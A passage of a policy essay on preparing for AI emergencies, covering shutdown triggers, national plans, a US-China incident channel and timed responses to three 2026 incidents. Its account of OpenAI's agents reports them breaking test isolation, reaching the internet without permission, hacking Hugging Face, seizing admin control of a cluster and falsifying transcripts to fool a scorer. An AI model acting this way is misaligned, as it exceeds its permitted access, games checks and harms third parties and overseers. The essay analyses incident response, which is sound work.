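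The opposite mistake is to set the trigger so high that it never fires. This is tempting for a company whose business would suffer if it acted, and Anthropic's revisions show how far a threshold can move. Rehearsing with past incidents would show whether a trigger would have fired in time. The plan could also have the next action start automatically if nobody has ruled out a serious cause within two hours.

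Governments could abuse emergency powers, for instance by shutting down a company that had offended a minister or by using an incident to take control of its models. The law could let officials stop a model but not use it. It could also require written reasons, a quick review by a court and an expiry date, after which officials would need fresh approval. A judge could extend the order if the investigation was unfinished, so that a dangerous model would not restart just because a deadline had passed. Companies could abuse an emergency too, by citing security to hide an embarrassing failure, so an outside evaluator should see the full record.

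Switching AI off also becomes harder as more people depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, suddenly withdrawing it may hurt patients. A developer whose model writes most of its code and monitors its agents may be unable to investigate an incident without using the model that may have caused it. Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence as itself a form of loss of control, because people may become unable to agree to shut the systems off.

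Gruetzemacher's remedy is resilience, including backup supplies of food, medicine and power. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. Building this resilience seems more achievable than many safeguards, because the same supplies would help after an ordinary cyberattack or a flood. Smaller organisations could start by turning off their AI services for an afternoon to find out what stops working.

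None of the company's emergency controls work on a copy of the model that someone else holds. Gruetzemacher notes that even government restrictions on data centres and networks work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. For an open-weight model, a plan has to rely on defences such as software fixes and DNA screening, which are slower and involve far more people.

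### Who has a plan now?

China has gone furthest in including AI in its national emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

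A place on the list doesn't mean that officials are ready to stop a dangerous model. Zhang and colleagues write that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophes are underdeveloped. They recommend making developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then commitments, which would fill in the first two phases. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, and say less about how to respond once an emergency has begun.

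The European Union relies mostly on companies' own plans. Developers that sign its code of practice must define levels of risk, including at least one that no model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach that level. The estimates give officials time to prepare but do not specify what they should do.

The United States has parts of a plan. California and New York have reporting rules, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. Australia has a national crisis framework for all hazards, which officials could use in an AI emergency. A general framework can establish who coordinates the response, but ministers could not use it to determine whether a model is out of control or which computers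 to disconnect.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

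Before the summit, the US and China had discussed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

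Mistrust could stop governments from using the channel. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its country's models is causing trouble and may reveal what that model can do. The other government may suspect a trick. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would help by giving officials some experience of dealing with each other before a serious incident.

### Agreements drafted in advance

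Governments could also draft the agreements they would want in a crisis and leave them unsigned. A draft might define a reportable incident, name the people to call, and specify when one country will suspend computers at another's request. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that countries negotiate protocols in advance for simultaneous shutdowns and for separating their networks.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September governments had adopted one treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. They could move so quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already done most of the thinking in guidelines on both subjects, published in the two years before the accident. Governments had been unwilling to make those guidelines binding until the disaster.

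Governments can also agree on fair terms more easily while nobody knows whose model will cause the emergency. Once an American model has escaped into Chinese networks, or the reverse, each side will judge every clause by how it affects that case. And drafting an agreement requires less political will than signing one, so officials can begin while their leaders are still arguing about whether the danger is real.

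A draft agreement may not fit the emergency that occurs. For example, one written for a runaway model would be little help if a model were stolen. Separate short agreements on warnings, technical help and shutdowns would be easier to adapt than a single long treaty. The agreement on warnings should probably come first, because it would require the least from each government and the US-China channel already needs one. With a shutdown agreement, ministers would still face a hard decision during the emergency, but they could limit the debate to which data centres to close and for how long.

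## How fast have responses to real AI incidents been?

In the invented incident, Alder's duty officer stopped every agent half an hour after the first alert. Real responses in 2026 were mostly slower. Public records are detailed enough to time at least some of the steps in three cases: OpenAI's agents attacked another company, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the maintainers of a programming language rushed out fixes after researchers used AI to turn old bugs into working attacks. Each case has the same four steps: the problem begins, someone notices it, someone acts, and normal service returns.

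### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. Many of the agents had exercises that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

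The agents' first known misuse of a shared internal system came months earlier, on 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

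On 4 July the agents overloaded the system and it failed. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume on 7 July. By shortly after midnight the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although the other team had seen some of them six weeks earlier.

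Hugging Face was the first to report the break-in, saying on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but that it did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It recognised its own agents as the source only on 20 July, after an alert about their behaviour inside its network, and told the public a day later. Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its role, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

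| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First known misuse, 20 April | A team sees unauthorised activity, late May | About 5 weeks |
| A team sees unauthorised activity, late May | Staff start stopping the tests, 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | Staff start stopping the tests, 19 July | 22 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | The alert that led OpenAI to it, 19 July | 8 days |
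| Alert, 12:03 UTC on 19 July | Staff start stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI had plenty of evidence for most of this time, but different people had seen different parts of it and nobody had put the parts together. Even the final five and a half hours were a long time for the agents, who used them to gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Timing may also have slowed the response, since the June alert, the outage, the start of the break-in and the final alert all fell on weekends.

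OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face either. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why they ended then.

OpenAI's products kept working throughout. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but then found another version still running on 29 July. It has since allowed such models back one task at a time, so there is no single date for the return to normal. News that a second company had been affected became public on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

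OpenAI's most useful change afterwards was to its rules for stopping an activity. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt a class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It tightened network access and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing.

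OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for.

The dates also come almost entirely from OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, but their work did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing why they didn't.

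Less severe incidents have happened at other companies. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, including Google. Without dated accounts like OpenAI's, we can't tell whether those companies noticed their incidents any faster than OpenAI did.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

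On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week while keeping tight limits on the more capable Mythos, according to The Independent's *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Both models were offline by the end of the day.

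The department used an "is-informed letter", which requires one named company to get a licence for particular exports. Such a letter needs no new law or public consultation, so it can take effect at once, whereas an ordinary federal rule takes years. US export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The licence requirement therefore covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

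The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic described its basis as "national security authorities" and said officials were concerned about reported ways of getting round the models' safety controls. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when officials learned of the problem or how serious it was. If the problem began with Fable's release, officials noticed it and decided how to respond in less than a week. They moved quickly partly because no other government departments reviewed the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress the law did not require such a review.

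The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. A company that already verified its users' nationality could have complied with far less disruption.

Restoring access took much longer. In late June, the government first allowed selected trusted partners to use the models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to safeguards that Anthropic added. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without that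 information, another company could not know what it would have to do to end a similar order.

The use of export law was contentious. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented because the department was applying laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. An executive order earlier in June had set out a voluntary framework for government access to new models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is still licensing in practice. OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

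This criticism is fair. A company that has seen officials switch off a competitor's product within a week of its release has good reason to ask permission first. A formal licensing system would at least have published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. But the episode also showed that the US government can get a model withdrawn within a day, which many people would have doubted.

### The emergency repair of PHP

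An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws that had existed for more than a decade. Researchers found the underlying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif built working attacks with the help of AI and reported them privately. The decision to leave the bugs alone was reasonable until better AI made them exploitable, and the maintainers learned that this had happened only when Calif contacted them.

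Fixing the flaws still took months. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, blamed the slow progress on one of them on a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security and tries to reproduce every report before reaching a verdict (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026).

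Then the flaws' official identifiers leaked, and the team brought the release forward by a day. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Daniel Scherzer submitted the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. The patches came out at 13:40 UTC, 20 minutes ahead of the new schedule. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the release.

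Cybersecurity agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not install the fixes immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation took some systems down, which left some readers unable to reach parts of Wikipedia. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩, 2026). *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Wikimedia finished its maintenance at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, just under 11 hours after the release.

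By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) later asked whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks does not answer that question, because the rush to install patches may have prevented them. Luck also played a part. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria pointed out that the flaws were very tricky to exploit, none of the public attack programs seemed to work, and the firms with working ones had kept them private.

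The October release did not end the emergency. Another related flaw became public two days later, and its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Yet another flaw, reported four days after that release, reopened the original line of attack.

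### Where the time went

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem begins | 20 April, break-in on 11 July | Unknown, perhaps Fable's release that week | Over a decade ago, with working attacks by 2026 |
| Someone notices | Late May | Unknown | 2024 for the bugs, 2026 for the attacks |
| Decisive action | 19 July | 12 June | 21 October |
| Normal service returns | No single date | 1 July | 22 October at Wikimedia, more repairs in November |
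| Longest delay once someone had noticed | Nearly 8 weeks, before action | 19 days, before normal service | About 2 years, before action |

Deciding took longest at OpenAI and in the PHP project, if deciding includes working out what the evidence meant. The people on call on 27 June had noticed the agents' activity and knew which test it came from, but they did not think it was serious enough to stop the test. Similarly, PHP's maintainers knew about the bugs but did not know that anyone could use them. In the timing condition, *n* was shorter than it looked afterwards and *d* was much longer.

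Carrying out the decision was quick by comparison. OpenAI began halting its tests within hours of the July alert, Anthropic withdrew its models on the day of the order, and PHP's maintainers could release a day early because the fixes were nearly ready. This is partly because all three had a simple action available that didn't require constructing a building or designing a chip.

OpenAI's new rule addresses the right delay, because staff now need a reason to continue a test instead of a reason to stop it. Under that rule, the June alert would probably have led to a pause two weeks before the break-in, if staff had considered it serious enough to page someone. PHP's maintainers could do something similar by rechecking old bugs once considered harmless whenever a much stronger model comes out.

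Several arrangements made in advance helped. OpenAI had a monitoring tool that raised alerts at weekends, although the first one came to nothing. The Commerce Department had a legal power it could use without waiting for Congress. The PHP Foundation had set up a grant-funded security team in May and added Daniel Scherzer in September to help with a flood of AI-assisted reports (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). His job was to work through weaknesses that did not count as security flaws, but six weeks later he sent out the emergency repair.

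The gaps were just as specific. OpenAI had no rule for passing a strange observation from a research team to the security team. Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from American ones, and the government had published no conditions for lifting its order. PHP had money for only a few specialists. None of these gaps would take years to fix, though PHP would need continued funding.

### What a faster or larger emergency would change

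OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised the alarm a day before the break-in. If so, staff who took the full hour to respond (30 minutes to be notified and 30 to decide) would still have had 23 hours to spare. Faster models, or more agents working in parallel, could use up much of that margin. If agents did everything 24 times as fast, the alarm would come an hour before the break-in. Staff would still be deciding as it happened, and only an automatic circuit breaker would act in time.

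The agents in July were also fairly easy to investigate. They wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. However, METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which the agents had added to fool an automated scorer. A system that seriously tried to hide from people could go unnoticed for much longer.

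Getting everyone who has to act to do so is harder than acting quickly. OpenAI could stop its own tests, and the Commerce Department could remove two models by writing to one company. Neither method would work on an open-weight model, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon. The PHP repair is a better guide to an emergency involving an open-weight model, because so many organisations had to install it. Large websites did so in hours. But PHP also runs on old home routers and storage devices, as Sanabria noted, and many of their owners will probably never install the repair.

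Three cases are too few for an average, and they are not a representative sample. An incident has a timeline only if someone notices it and publishes the dates. Incidents that nobody has noticed yet may have the longest delays, so responses are probably slower overall than these cases suggest.
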